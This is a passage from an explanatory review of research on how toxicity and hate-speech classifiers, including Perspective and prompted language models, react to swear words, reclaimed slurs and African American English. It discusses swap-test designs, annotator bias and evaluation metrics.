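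The other four pairs remove a slur or a sexist insult and put a neutral noun in its place, so they test something else. "These people don't mean us no good" no longer mentions women and no longer expresses contempt for them. A careful human might well change the label from "offensive" to "normal", in which case the flip is correct. In the message to a friend, on the other hand, "man" keeps the friendly meaning almost exactly, since the writer is evidently using a reclaimed slur. The Davidson-trained model went from "hate" to "offensive" and was probably wrong both times. (With three labels instead of two, a flip on a label-preserving edit can join two wrong predictions.)

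The last pair is the strangest because the classifier's label changed to "hate" after a racial slur and a sexist insult were removed. The reworded tweet reads "Too many people got relationship or man problems!", and its hashtag still contains "shit".

The total for all 6,000 tweets therefore combines at least two experiments. A large fall in flagged tweets could come almost entirely from replacing slurs with "man", or almost entirely from changing "ass" to "butt". Separate flip rates for each word would distinguish these cases, but Harris and colleagues report only the totals.

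The data-labelling company Surge AI tried a cleaner swap, though it is only an anecdote. Google's Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.93 to a fan's post that began "Holy shit!" and called an album amazing. A version with "Holy cow", which also had slightly different spelling and punctuation, scored 0.25. Under Perspective's own instructions, annotators were not supposed to label positive profanity as toxic, so the first score was an error. The company then collected 500 real posts with harmless profanity, and Perspective scored 61% of them above 0.9, compared with 87% of 500 posts with toxic profanity.

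### Which labels were right?

Harris and colleagues had no human labels for the tweets, so their figures measure how much the predictions changed, not how many were wrong. They argue that very few of the tweets were real hate speech, because Twitter moderated its platform and the tweets were still online when they downloaded them. Moderation misses a good deal, but the argument is reasonable for a rate as high as 27.89%. If the argument holds, most of the Founta-trained model's "hate" labels on the original tweets were false positives, and losing them was an improvement.

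Harris and colleagues define "offensive" as covering any text with offensive words, whether or not it hurts anyone. By that definition, the Davidson-trained model was right to call almost all the original tweets offensive. Its mistakes came on the reworded tweets, 64% of which it still called offensive although most no longer contained a swear word. Read this way, the result is nearly the reverse of the usual complaint that classifiers wrongly flag harmless swearing.

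How many of those labels were mistakes depends on how well the rewording worked. The researchers inspected 50 tweets and found that 39 (78%) had lost all their swear words and kept the same meaning. The rewording failed in the other 11. With so small a sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%. If it was 22% and the model rightly called every failure offensive, then more than half of the successful rewrites must also have kept the offensive label.

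The two kinds of failure also distort the results in opposite directions. A leftover swear word makes the effect of swearing look too small, because the "clean" version still contains profanity, while a replacement that removes an insult makes the effect look too large. The 11 failures are not broken down by type, so the net direction of the distortion is unknown.

### What changes with a different dictionary

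Most of these problems come from the choice of replacement words. Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023) showed how much that choice matters when they repeated the swear-word part of the study in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. Harris and colleagues had not released their code, so the team followed the written description. They trained new BERT models on the same two datasets, compiled their own dictionary of swear words and replacements, and ran the models on the original and censored AAE tweets.

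The result went in the same direction as in the original study, with both models labelling the censored text hateful, offensive or abusive less often. But Bose and colleagues found the labels "very sensitive" to the dictionary. They could not recreate a comparable dictionary from the published method, and some details of the model training were also missing. They tried to contact the original researchers but did not reach them before submitting their own paper.

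In their project notes, Bose and Pandey (2023) say they started from the LIWC list of swear words and took the most similar words by cosine similarity. This resembles the method Harris and colleagues used, but they had added many swear words of their own, and word2vec can produce different neighbours with each training run. Two teams following the same instructions could therefore replace different words with different substitutes.

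The replication makes it more credible that removing swear words makes these classifiers flag fewer tweets. It also means that 32 points is not the general size of the effect, because the figure would change with a different dictionary, even with the same tweets and the same type of model.

### A better test

A better experiment would start with pairs of words that differ in offensiveness and little else. Some can be found in Ofcom's 2021 ratings, such as "shit" and "crap". Slurs would need a separate experiment, and the researchers would have to discard sentences in which the milder word breaks an idiom.

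An experiment should try several replacements for each strong word, so that one odd substitute cannot decide the result. Balkır and colleagues do this when they measure a word's necessity. They tried generating the substitutes with BERT, but it put nearly all its probability on one or a few very common words, so they switched to a model that produces more varied replacements.

*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applies the idea on a larger scale, to the names of groups. It took 2,649 comments and replaced the group in each with every other group on a list. A language model then estimated how probable each version was as a piece of text, by adding up the logarithms of the probability of each word given the words before it:

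*log P(text) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(word n | all earlier words)*

The researchers kept only the versions at least as probable as the original, which left 49,104, or about 19 per comment. A similar filter would also remove many clumsy swaps of swear words, but it wouldn't measure whether the new sentence is as offensive as the old one, and it would favour common words over rare ones.

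People have to make that judgment, and they should label every version without knowing which is the original. In 2023, *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks* reported that no dataset was known to have labels for offence both before and after such edits. Two later studies come close to providing one.

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected sentences containing 599 slang or offensive expressions and asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to paraphrase them, without telling it to tone anything down. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics, who did not know which sentences were paraphrases, then sorted the originals and paraphrases into four categories: "formal/polite", "informal", "derogatory" and "taboo". Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing,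 and 51.6% had become informal.

A sentence in the top category can only stay there or move down, so some of this fall could be ordinary disagreement between annotators. Ferrara and colleagues therefore used Bowker's test, which compares the number of texts that moved from category *i* to category *j* with the number that moved back:

*χ² = sum over all pairs of categories of (n_ij − n_ji)² ÷ (n_ij + n_ji)*

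Random disagreement should move about as many labels up as down, which would keep this sum small. For the human labels it was 138, far too large to be chance, so the paraphrases were milder.

The researchers then gave the same sentences to 12 automatic classifiers, six of them small language models. None agreed with the experts on more than 55% of the labels. Some of the language models tended to give both versions the same label, which was often a mistake because the experts had judged the versions to be different. In a swap test without human labels, these models would have looked stable. The study can't isolate the effect of swear words, since GPT-4o-mini rewrote whole sentences.

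In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 tweets by non-binary users that contained a slur, replaced the slur with a blank, and filled the blank with several different slurs in turn. Two transgender or non-binary annotators judged each combination twice, once assuming that the writer belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming that the writer did not. The design is close to what a test of swearing needs, but it replaces one slur with another rather than a strong profanity with a milder one. The sample was also unrepresentative, because the researchers picked tweets that the classifier Detoxify scored as highly toxic, so similar classifiers were bound to do badly on them.

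A good test also needs edits that *should* change the label. Without them, a classifier that gave every text the same label would pass. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) describes such edits, in which someone changes as little as possible to turn a sexist tweet into a non-sexist one. Two further controls would take little extra work. Replacing one neutral word with another would show how often the classifier changes its label for no good reason, and giving annotators some unedited texts twice would show how often they change theirs.

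With human labels for both versions, a single flip rate splits into two error rates:

*unjustified flips = flips among pairs whose human label stayed the same ÷ all such pairs*

*missed changes = unchanged predictions among pairs whose human label changed ÷ all such pairs*

Suppose two classifiers are tested on different sets of 1,000 pairs and each flips its label on 390, close to the highest estimate for Harris and colleagues' Davidson-trained model. In the first set, the human label changes in 400 pairs. The classifier flips on 380 of those and on 10 of the other 600, so it misses 5% of the real changes and flips wrongly on fewer than 2% of the remaining pairs. In the second set, the human label changes in only 100 pairs. The classifier flips on 50 of those and on 340 of the other 900, so it misses half of the real changes and flips wrongly on 38% of the remaining pairs.

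## Reclaimed slurs and African American English

A swap test requires knowing how a careful human would label each version of the text. For reclaimed slurs and some everyday phrases in African American English, a careful human often can't choose a label without knowing who wrote the post, and most classifiers are given only the text.

### "Ass" as a pronoun and an intensifier

In AAE, "ass" has at least two uses that don't refer to a body part or insult anyone. *VALUE* (2022), which gives rules for rewriting standard English sentences in AAE, describes both. After a possessive, the word works much like a pronoun, so "I divorced his ass" means "I divorced him". Attached to an adjective, it adds emphasis, as in "some random-ass bar" or "a cold-ass day". The adjective has to describe something that comes in degrees. A day can be very cold, but a project can't be very finished, so AAE speakers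 don't say "this finished-ass project".

Replacing "his ass" with "him" in "I divorced his ass" keeps the meaning. Sap and colleagues used Perspective to score similar pairs for toxicity. "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, and "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%. A greeting to a friend that contained a form of the n-word scored 90%, compared with 7% for "What's up, bro!" The differences are large, though the examples were hand-picked, based on phrases that a linguist had described as inoffensive to AAE speakers.

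A text in AAE can get a higher toxicity score even if it contains no keyword. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, changed "I can't forget you" to "Cant fuhgit you". Perspective's score rose from 0.04 to 0.24, and Detoxify's rose from 0.03 to 0.76, perhaps because "fuhgit" looks like a disguised swear word. The score from a version of Detoxify whose developers had tried to reduce such bias still rose from 0.02 to 0.53.

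Resende and colleagues also counted AAE expressions in tweets, YouTube film reviews and two sets of recorded interviews. Texts with more of these expressions tended to get higher toxicity scores or more negative sentiment scores, even after the researchers accounted for grammar and other features of the wording. The effect was weaker in the interviews. Harris and colleagues found that AAE verb forms barely affected their classifiers' labels, but did not test spelling or most of this vocabulary.

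### What changes when a group reclaims a slur

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, a former slur becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has in many settings. In insular reclamation, of which the n-word is the best-known example, members use the word to express closeness to one another, but it remains unacceptable from outsiders.

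This difference affects how much a classifier can learn from the text. "We fought hard for queer rights" is friendly whoever writes it, but a greeting containing the n-word may be affectionate from one writer and insulting from another, even when the wording is identical.

Classifiers have mislabelled reclaimed slurs even when the text contained enough evidence to label them correctly. The sentence about queer rights comes from *HateCheck*, whose creators wrote its test sentences to be clear-cut. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that the four classifiers in the original *HateCheck* tests got only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs right, while they labelled harmless profanity almost perfectly. They attribute this to training data that contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. Their explanation fits how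 classifiers weight words that appear mostly under one label, but nobody tested it by changing the training data.

For other posts, the text alone doesn't show whether they are harmful. Dorn and colleagues filled blanks in tweets with different slurs and asked transgender and non-binary annotators to judge the results. The annotators called 15.5% of the posts harmful if the writer belonged to the group that the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the writer did not.

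If half of the writers belong to the group, a moderator who gave every post the same label would be wrong about half the time. One who ignored the text and called a post harmful only if an outsider wrote it would be wrong about 17% of the time, with posts that annotators were unsure about counted as harmless. Some of this advantage comes from the definition of harm that Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators. Most of the behaviour it listed, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority, counted as harmful only if an outsider did it. The annotators would probably have treated insiders and outsiders somewhat differently without this definition, but the figures can't show how large the difference would have been.

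The choice of slur to fill the blank explained at most 5% of the variation in the same annotators' judgments, but at least 19% of the variation in the scores of three language models that had no information about the writer. The models therefore depended more on the particular keyword than people from the affected community did.

### Dialect in the training labels

If annotators misread AAE, a classifier trained on their labels will reproduce their errors. Sap and colleagues looked for this in two datasets, one from Davidson and colleagues and the other from Founta and colleagues. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, using the tweets' locations and US census data on race. The program gives the probability that a tweet is in AAE and the probability that it is in "White-aligned" English.

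The probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson data and at 0.36 with the "abusive" label in the Founta data. The correlation was only 0.14 for Founta's "hateful" label and slightly negative, at −0.06, for Davidson's "hate speech" label.

Sap and colleagues tested whether a single word was responsible by removing all the tweets that contained a given word and recalculating the correlations, for each word in turn. Without two forms of the n-word, the correlation with "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05, so it depended largely on one keyword. The correlation with "abusive" depended less on any single word. It dropped only slightly without "ass" and rose to 0.38 without the n-word.

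They then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on unseen tweets. The table shows how often each network gave a label to tweets that should not have had it.

| Training data and wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson, "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |
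| Founta, "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The Davidson-trained network labeled nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, five times the rate for White-aligned tweets. The last row shows the opposite mistake, labeling a tweet from another category as harmless. The Founta-trained network made this mistake far more often with White-aligned tweets than with AAE tweets.

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this. The Davidson-trained network labelled 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly, compared with 87.5% of White-aligned ones. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets but got only 5.7% of all AAE tweets wrong, so the annotators can have labelled no more than about 12% of the AAE tweets in that test as inoffensive. A classifier could therefore achieve high accuracy on the AAE tweets in this dataset by flagging nearly all of them.

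These false-positive rates use the original annotators' labels as the correct answers. If an annotator labeled a harmless AAE tweet offensive, a network that did the same counted as correct, so the true rates could be higher.

The correlations are harder to interpret, because the annotators are only one possible cause. If AAE speakers use some Hatebase words in friendly ways, Davidson and colleagues' search would have gathered AAE tweets containing those words and left out most ordinary AAE tweets. Dialect would then be associated with offensive language in the dataset even if every annotator understood AAE perfectly.

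Sap and colleagues also ran the networks on tweets from outside the two datasets. On average, the Davidson-trained network gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive, and White-aligned tweets 18.5%. In a second collection, from 4,132 people who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for tweets by African Americans and 13.5% for tweets by White people. The smaller gap makes sense, because many African Americans don't tweet in AAE and some other people do. Treating all of the gap as bias assumes that tweets in the two dialects are, on average, equally offensive. Sap and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it.

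The pattern extends beyond two datasets. A separate 2019 study, which Sabadin and colleagues summarise, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all five flagged AAE as abusive substantially more often than standard American English.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

If annotators call AAE tweets offensive because they don't recognise the dialect, pointing it out should change their labels. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and three separate groups of paid workers. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and the third also saw the writer's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Five workers in each group judged each tweet, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

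| AAE tweets | Tweet only | With likely dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 110 | 143 | 81 |
| "Yes", it could offend someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes", it offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers less likely to say that an AAE tweet could offend someone. Workers were also less likely to say that the tweet offended them personally, but this drop was statistically significant only when they saw the tweeter's likely race.

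Along with the dialect label, the workers received instructions saying that people consider the suffix "-ass" and a form of the n-word harmless in AAE. Workers may have reconsidered the tweets in light of the dialect, or they may have done what the instructions implied. Another group that saw the label without this advice would have separated the two explanations. Sap and colleagues add that about 75% of the workers were White and that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

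The experiment shows that the same AAE tweet can get a different label depending on what the annotator knows. The annotator's beliefs may also affect the label. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

### Disagreement within the communities

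One remedy is to ask people from the communities that use this language to judge the posts. Chance and colleagues did this in their study IYKYK ("if you know, you know"). They chose 100 posts containing the n-word, 100 containing a homophobic slur and 100 containing the b-word, a sexist slur. The posts came from Twitter and three existing datasets. The 21 annotators belonged to the communities concerned, and six to nine of them judged each post. The researchers recruited them through professional groups such as Black in AI and Queer in AI and deliberately gave them no training.

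Annotators said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, who its target was and how it was used in the post. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, once assuming the writer belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming the writer did not.

Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

*α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

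An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high. The reporting percentages in the table come from the study's published counts. The last two rows show the average distance between the share of annotators who would report a post and Perspective's score for "identity attack".

| | n-word | Homophobic slur | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
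| Would report, if writer is in the group | 24% | 29% | 41% |
| Would report, if writer is outside it | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| Agreement on "derogatory" | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on reporting, writer in the group | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Agreement on reporting, writer outside it | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Distance from Perspective, writer in the group | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Distance from Perspective, writer outside it | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

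The writer's assumed identity changed the share of "report" answers by 30 percentage points for the n-word and 16 for the b-word. Even so, annotators would have reported about a quarter to two-fifths of the posts when they assumed the writer belonged to the group, and left more than 40% unreported when they assumed the writer was an outsider.

They also did not agree on which posts to report. Agreement was at most 0.33 on every question, and on whether to report outsiders who use the n-word, it was slightly lower than random answers would produce. Chance and colleagues argue that such disagreement reflects real differences in experience and should not be treated as error. Their seven interviews support this. For instance, one transgender interviewee saw the homophobic slur as belonging to gay men and did not feel entitled to reclaim it.

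Some of the disagreement probably arose because annotators saw the posts without profiles or conversations and had to imagine the setting. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it to be about Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Other posts used the b-word for an actual dog and the homophobic slur in its British sense of "cigarette".

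Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word were much closer to what annotators wanted for posts by outsiders than for posts by members of the group, and none was below 0.40. For the homophobic slur, its scores were not close to what annotators wanted for either group. The match was best for the b-word, which people of all kinds now use casually. The comparison is imperfect because Perspective estimates how likely readers are to see an identity attack, not how many members of a community would report the post.

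### Eight newer systems on the same posts

Google is retiring Perspective, and language models are among its likely replacements. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models on the IYKYK posts. Four are built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard), and four are general-purpose (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama). All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how the best current models would perform.

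The correct answer for each post was the majority view of the IYKYK annotators on whether the slur was "reclaimed" or "derogatory". Chance and Chang compared the systems' answers with it using Cohen's kappa:

*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

The annotators considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often but have a kappa of 0. Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. They were highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where Llama 3.1 had the only positive score, 0.04. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones.

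Chance and Chang then gave the systems that accept instructions a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". Results improved for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma but got worse for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation ended up more accurate than the program that always answers "reclaimed".

ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post breaks a written policy. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, though labeling every post as reclaimed would have scored about 0.74. The improvement can also mislead because the probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts as well, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.15. The new sentence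 therefore worked much like a higher threshold for flagging posts.

Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change models' explanations more than their decisions. With definitions in the prompt, words from it such as "identity" and "camaraderie" became the most characteristic terms in explanations of "reclaimed" answers for all three slurs, displacing more specific observations, such as a playful tone. "Reclamatory", also from the prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a post was *derogatory*.

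However, the two prompts also differed in what they included about the writer. The IYKYK annotators had answered the question about reclamation assuming that the writer belonged to the group. The longer prompt included the same assumption, but the shorter one did not. Some of the disagreement under the shorter prompt may therefore come from models answering a different question, and some of the improvement may come from the information about the writer rather than the definitions.

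### A "harmful" flag does not mean "derogatory"

Three of the moderation systems can't output "reclaimed" or "derogatory" as labels, so Chance and Chang mapped each system's output to one of the two. They counted a post as derogatory if Llama Guard 3 classified it as unsafe, if WildGuard classified it as a harmful request, or if ShieldGemma gave it more than a 50% probability of violating its hate-speech policy. They counted every other post as reclaimed.

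This translation can cause two kinds of error. A system may flag a friendly use of a slur because the same post contains a threat or sexual content. It may also correctly not flag a contemptuous remark because it is too mild to break the system's policy. For Llama Guard 3, at least, the first kind of error seems rare, since "hate" was by far the most common reason for its flags.

WildGuard had the worst result, an F1 score of 0, because it flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers designed it mainly to check requests to chatbots rather than tweets to friends, so the score is weak evidence of whether it can recognise reclamation. Still, a platform that deleted everything WildGuard flagged would delete every reclaimed post in this collection.

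ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group. Flagging a friendly use of the n-word might follow the first rule and violate the second, so it isn't clear that the model misapplied the policy.

Chance and Chang also converted the human labels for their test, which they acknowledge lost some distinctions. They counted a use as "derogatory" if most annotators had chosen "neither" when asked which kind of reclamation was present, but "neither" can also include uses that refer to cigarettes or a dog. A use can also be both reclaimed and derogatory. For the n-word, annotators chose "neither" in 161 of 600 judgments but called the use derogatory in 276. In at least 115 judgments, the same annotator therefore called a use derogatory and also, supposing the writer belonged to the group, a form of reclamation.

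### Should a classifier know who is writing?

The case for using the writer's identity is strong in principle. Annotators in both Dorn and colleagues' study and IYKYK changed many of their judgments of the same words when the assumed writer changed. A classifier without that information can't adjust its labels in this way, and Perspective in effect treated the n-word as if an outsider had written it.

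Using this to classify posts more accurately has been difficult. Dorn and colleagues told three language models, all from 2023 or earlier, that the writer belonged to the group. The models' F1 scores for detecting harm in those posts were still no higher than 0.39. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the best score to 0.53.

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to identify reclaimed uses of LGBTQ+ slurs and related terms in 4,983 Italian, Spanish and English posts. The Italian and Spanish posts came with the writers' profile descriptions, which platforms also have, but the English posts did not. Agreement between human annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. The profiles may have helped, but the languages also differed in their posts, their annotators and how rare reclaimed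 uses were, and agreement was only half as high for Spanish as for Italian even though both had profiles.

*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) describes a system that first learned to predict whether a writer was likely to belong to the LGBTQ+ community, then used what it had learned to classify the slur. It did about as well as an ordinary BERT model in both Italian and Spanish.

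Inferring a writer's identity is also unreliable. In the data of Sap and colleagues, the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at only 0.21 with whether its writer reported being African American. Profiles can be empty, out of date or false. Even an accurate guess could do harm, because the platform would hold a record of a user's race or sexuality without their consent, and somebody could use it against them. Chance and colleagues oppose such predictions for this reason, although their results show how much the writer's identity matters.

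Even if a writer's identity were known for certain, members of a group can use a slur to demean one another. Dorn and colleagues' annotators considered some posts harmful even if a member wrote them, and most of those posts applied the slur to someone else. A rule that exempted members would leave the targets of those posts unprotected. Membership can also be disputed, as the transgender interviewee's view of the homophobic slur shows.

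Using evidence in the post itself avoids many of these problems. One tweet in Dorn and colleagues' collection joked that not all members of a group can code and that "some of us" are not very clever. The word "us" identifies the writer as a member without any profile or prediction. But the models they tested made little use of such clues. When annotators agreed that the text showed the writer was a member, about 19 in 20 of the posts that GPT-3.5 flagged were harmless.

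For posts without such clues, Chance and Chang suggest human review and a larger role for the communities in setting the rules. A reviewer who can see the whole conversation has more context than a classifier that sees one sentence. But the platform would still have to decide whose judgment to follow, since the IYKYK annotators came from the relevant communities and disagreed about most of what they read.

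## Language models as moderators

A platform that uses a trained classifier can change its rule by moving the threshold or by labelling new examples and retraining. With a prompted language model, it only has to rewrite the instructions. The same model could be told to ignore swearing on a forum for adults and to flag even "damn" on a forum for children.

A prompted model can still produce a score. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, offered models two answers, (A) to flag a text and (B) to leave it alone, and computed a score from the probabilities of the two letters:

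*score = P(A) ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]*

Choosing the more probable letter is the same as applying a threshold of 0.5 to this score.

Prompted language models differ from trained classifiers mainly in how they learn the influence of a word. A fine-tuned BERT model learns much of it from labelled examples, which people can count. A prompted model learns it from a vast amount of ordinary text and from later safety training, and users usually can't inspect either. An instruction to ignore swearing therefore has to override whatever the model already associates with swear words.

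Those associations extend beyond swear words to topics. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to invent short scenarios around harmless comments, then measured which topics became more prominent in the scenarios. Models tended to connect the comments they wrongly flagged with particular topics. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer false alarms than less advanced models, but its false alarms were more strongly tied to topics. Putting a topic cue before a comment changed how often models flagged it.

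### The end of Perspective

Many users of trained classifiers now need a replacement because Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, is shutting down Perspective. The service will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped handling access requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another system.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When other researchers rescored an unchanged collection of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts. After the shutdown, researchers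 can compare new systems with those scores but can't run new swap tests on Perspective.

Replacing Perspective may not reduce sensitivity to profanity. The documentation for Detoxify, the most used open alternative, warns that the model scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are more flexible because they take a written policy as part of the input. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, this leaves the definition of offensive language to whoever writes the prompt. A platform that edits its prompt without keeping the old version will find it hard to explain why its labels changed.

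Some forums have already switched to prompted language models. On *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support page for forum software, one participant wrote that customers were using one because they could adapt it to each community. Another replied that Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough for their community.

### Testing swearing and hate separately

To check whether a moderator confuses swearing with hate, researchers need texts that contain one without the other. Röttger and colleagues included such texts in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short texts for 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, and 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hate.

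The table shows some of the original test results, as percentages of correct answers. The two BERT models were trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets, with every label except "hateful" merged into "non-hateful".

| Test | Texts | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | 144 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| Hate expressed with profanity | 140 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 |
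| Harmless profanity | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |

All three systems could tell hateful from harmless profanity, at least in simple sentences. The merged labels probably helped BERT, because its training data included thousands of profane tweets labelled "non-hateful". For Perspective, Röttger and colleagues used the "identity attack" score instead of the general toxicity score. The general toxicity score might have done much worse on harmless profanity.

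*Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, March 2026) used *HateCheck* to test whether language models treat profanity as a sign of hate. It tested Perspective, the guard model Llama Guard 3 and four general-purpose models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B). The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025 and are small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters (the "B" in their names). The prompt asked whether a text contained hate speech but did not define the term, so the general-purpose models' answers depended on the meaning they had learned for it.

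Ye and colleagues divided the texts into four categories by whether they were hateful and whether they were profane, counting slurs as profanity. However, the selection rules printed in their paper can't be right, because they put harmless profanity in the "hateful and profane" category and hateful slurs in the category for texts that are neither. Three of the four rules seem to be in the wrong rows. The table gives the likely intended rules, with counts from the original English *HateCheck*.

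| Category | Probable rule | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and profane | Hate expressed with slurs or profanity | 284 |
| Hateful, not profane | All other hateful texts | 2,279 |
| Harmless and profane | Harmless profanity | 100 |
| Harmless, not profane | All other non-hateful texts | 1,065 |

The reported results fit these rules, so the mistake is probably only in the printed table. But the category names are also imprecise. The last category includes 81 reclaimed slurs and 30 harmless words that look like slurs, unless Ye and colleagues left them out, as *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which they cite, does. It also includes "I will hurt you" and "Death to all capitalists", which are non-hateful only because they don't target a protected group. About 60% of the texts in this category quote or negate hate, or express hostility towards something other than a protected group.

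### Mask, tag and added profanity

In profane texts, Ye and colleagues replaced the keyword with a blank marker or with a tag containing the word "profanity". In texts without profanity, they added a general swear word at the end.

| Edit | Milder example |
|---|---|
| None | "The damn train is late again." |
| Mask | "The [blank] train is late again." |
| Tag | "The [profanity] train is late again." |
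| Addition | "The museum opens at nine. Damn." |

The mask hides both the word and the fact that it was a profanity, while the tag hides only the word. Comparing them makes it possible to divide the total effect of masking into two parts:

*accuracy on originals − accuracy with mask = (accuracy on originals − accuracy with tag) + (accuracy with tag − accuracy with mask)*

The first bracket measures the model's reaction to the particular word, and the second measures its reaction to profanity in general. Suppose a model classifies 90% of the original texts correctly, 87% of the tagged ones and 65% of the masked ones. Masking lowers its accuracy by 25 points, and only 3 of those points come from the particular word.

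On hateful and profane texts, the mask substantially lowered every system's accuracy, Perspective's the most. The tag lowered accuracy much less, and Qwen 3 8B was slightly more accurate with the tag than with the original words. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models depended more on the presence of profanity than on particular words.

This conclusion needs some caution because about half of these texts contain a slur. If a mask replaces the slur in "You are just a [slur] to me", a careful human might no longer call the sentence hateful, so the lower accuracy may partly reflect correct changes of label. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that masking can change the meaning of some texts. With the tag, a reader can still tell that the sentence is an insult and may guess that the missing word was a slur, so the tag may preserve accuracy by keeping some of the hateful meaning.

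The results for harmless profanity are easier to interpret because masking the swear word doesn't change the correct label. "I wish someone could get me the [blank] out of here" is as harmless as the original. Masking raised accuracy sharply, often to nearly 100%, so the models had called many of the originals hateful because of the swear word. The two BERT models almost never made this error on this test.

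Adding a swear word had little effect on hateful texts that contained no profanity, which most of the language models still recognised as hateful, but it greatly reduced accuracy on harmless texts. Some of the changed labels may be justified too. *HateCheck* includes neutral sentences such as "I live with two Muslims". With "Damn" after it, the sentence could express annoyance at the housemates for being Muslim. Ye and colleagues chose general swear words to avoid changing the meaning, but they don't report asking people to label the edited texts.

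### What the tag leaves open

The tag shows that a profanity was present but not how strong it was, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that reacts to profanity in general from one that also reacts to its strength. Replacing "shit" with "crap" should change few of the first model's labels, provided that it counts "crap" as profanity, but could change many of the second's.

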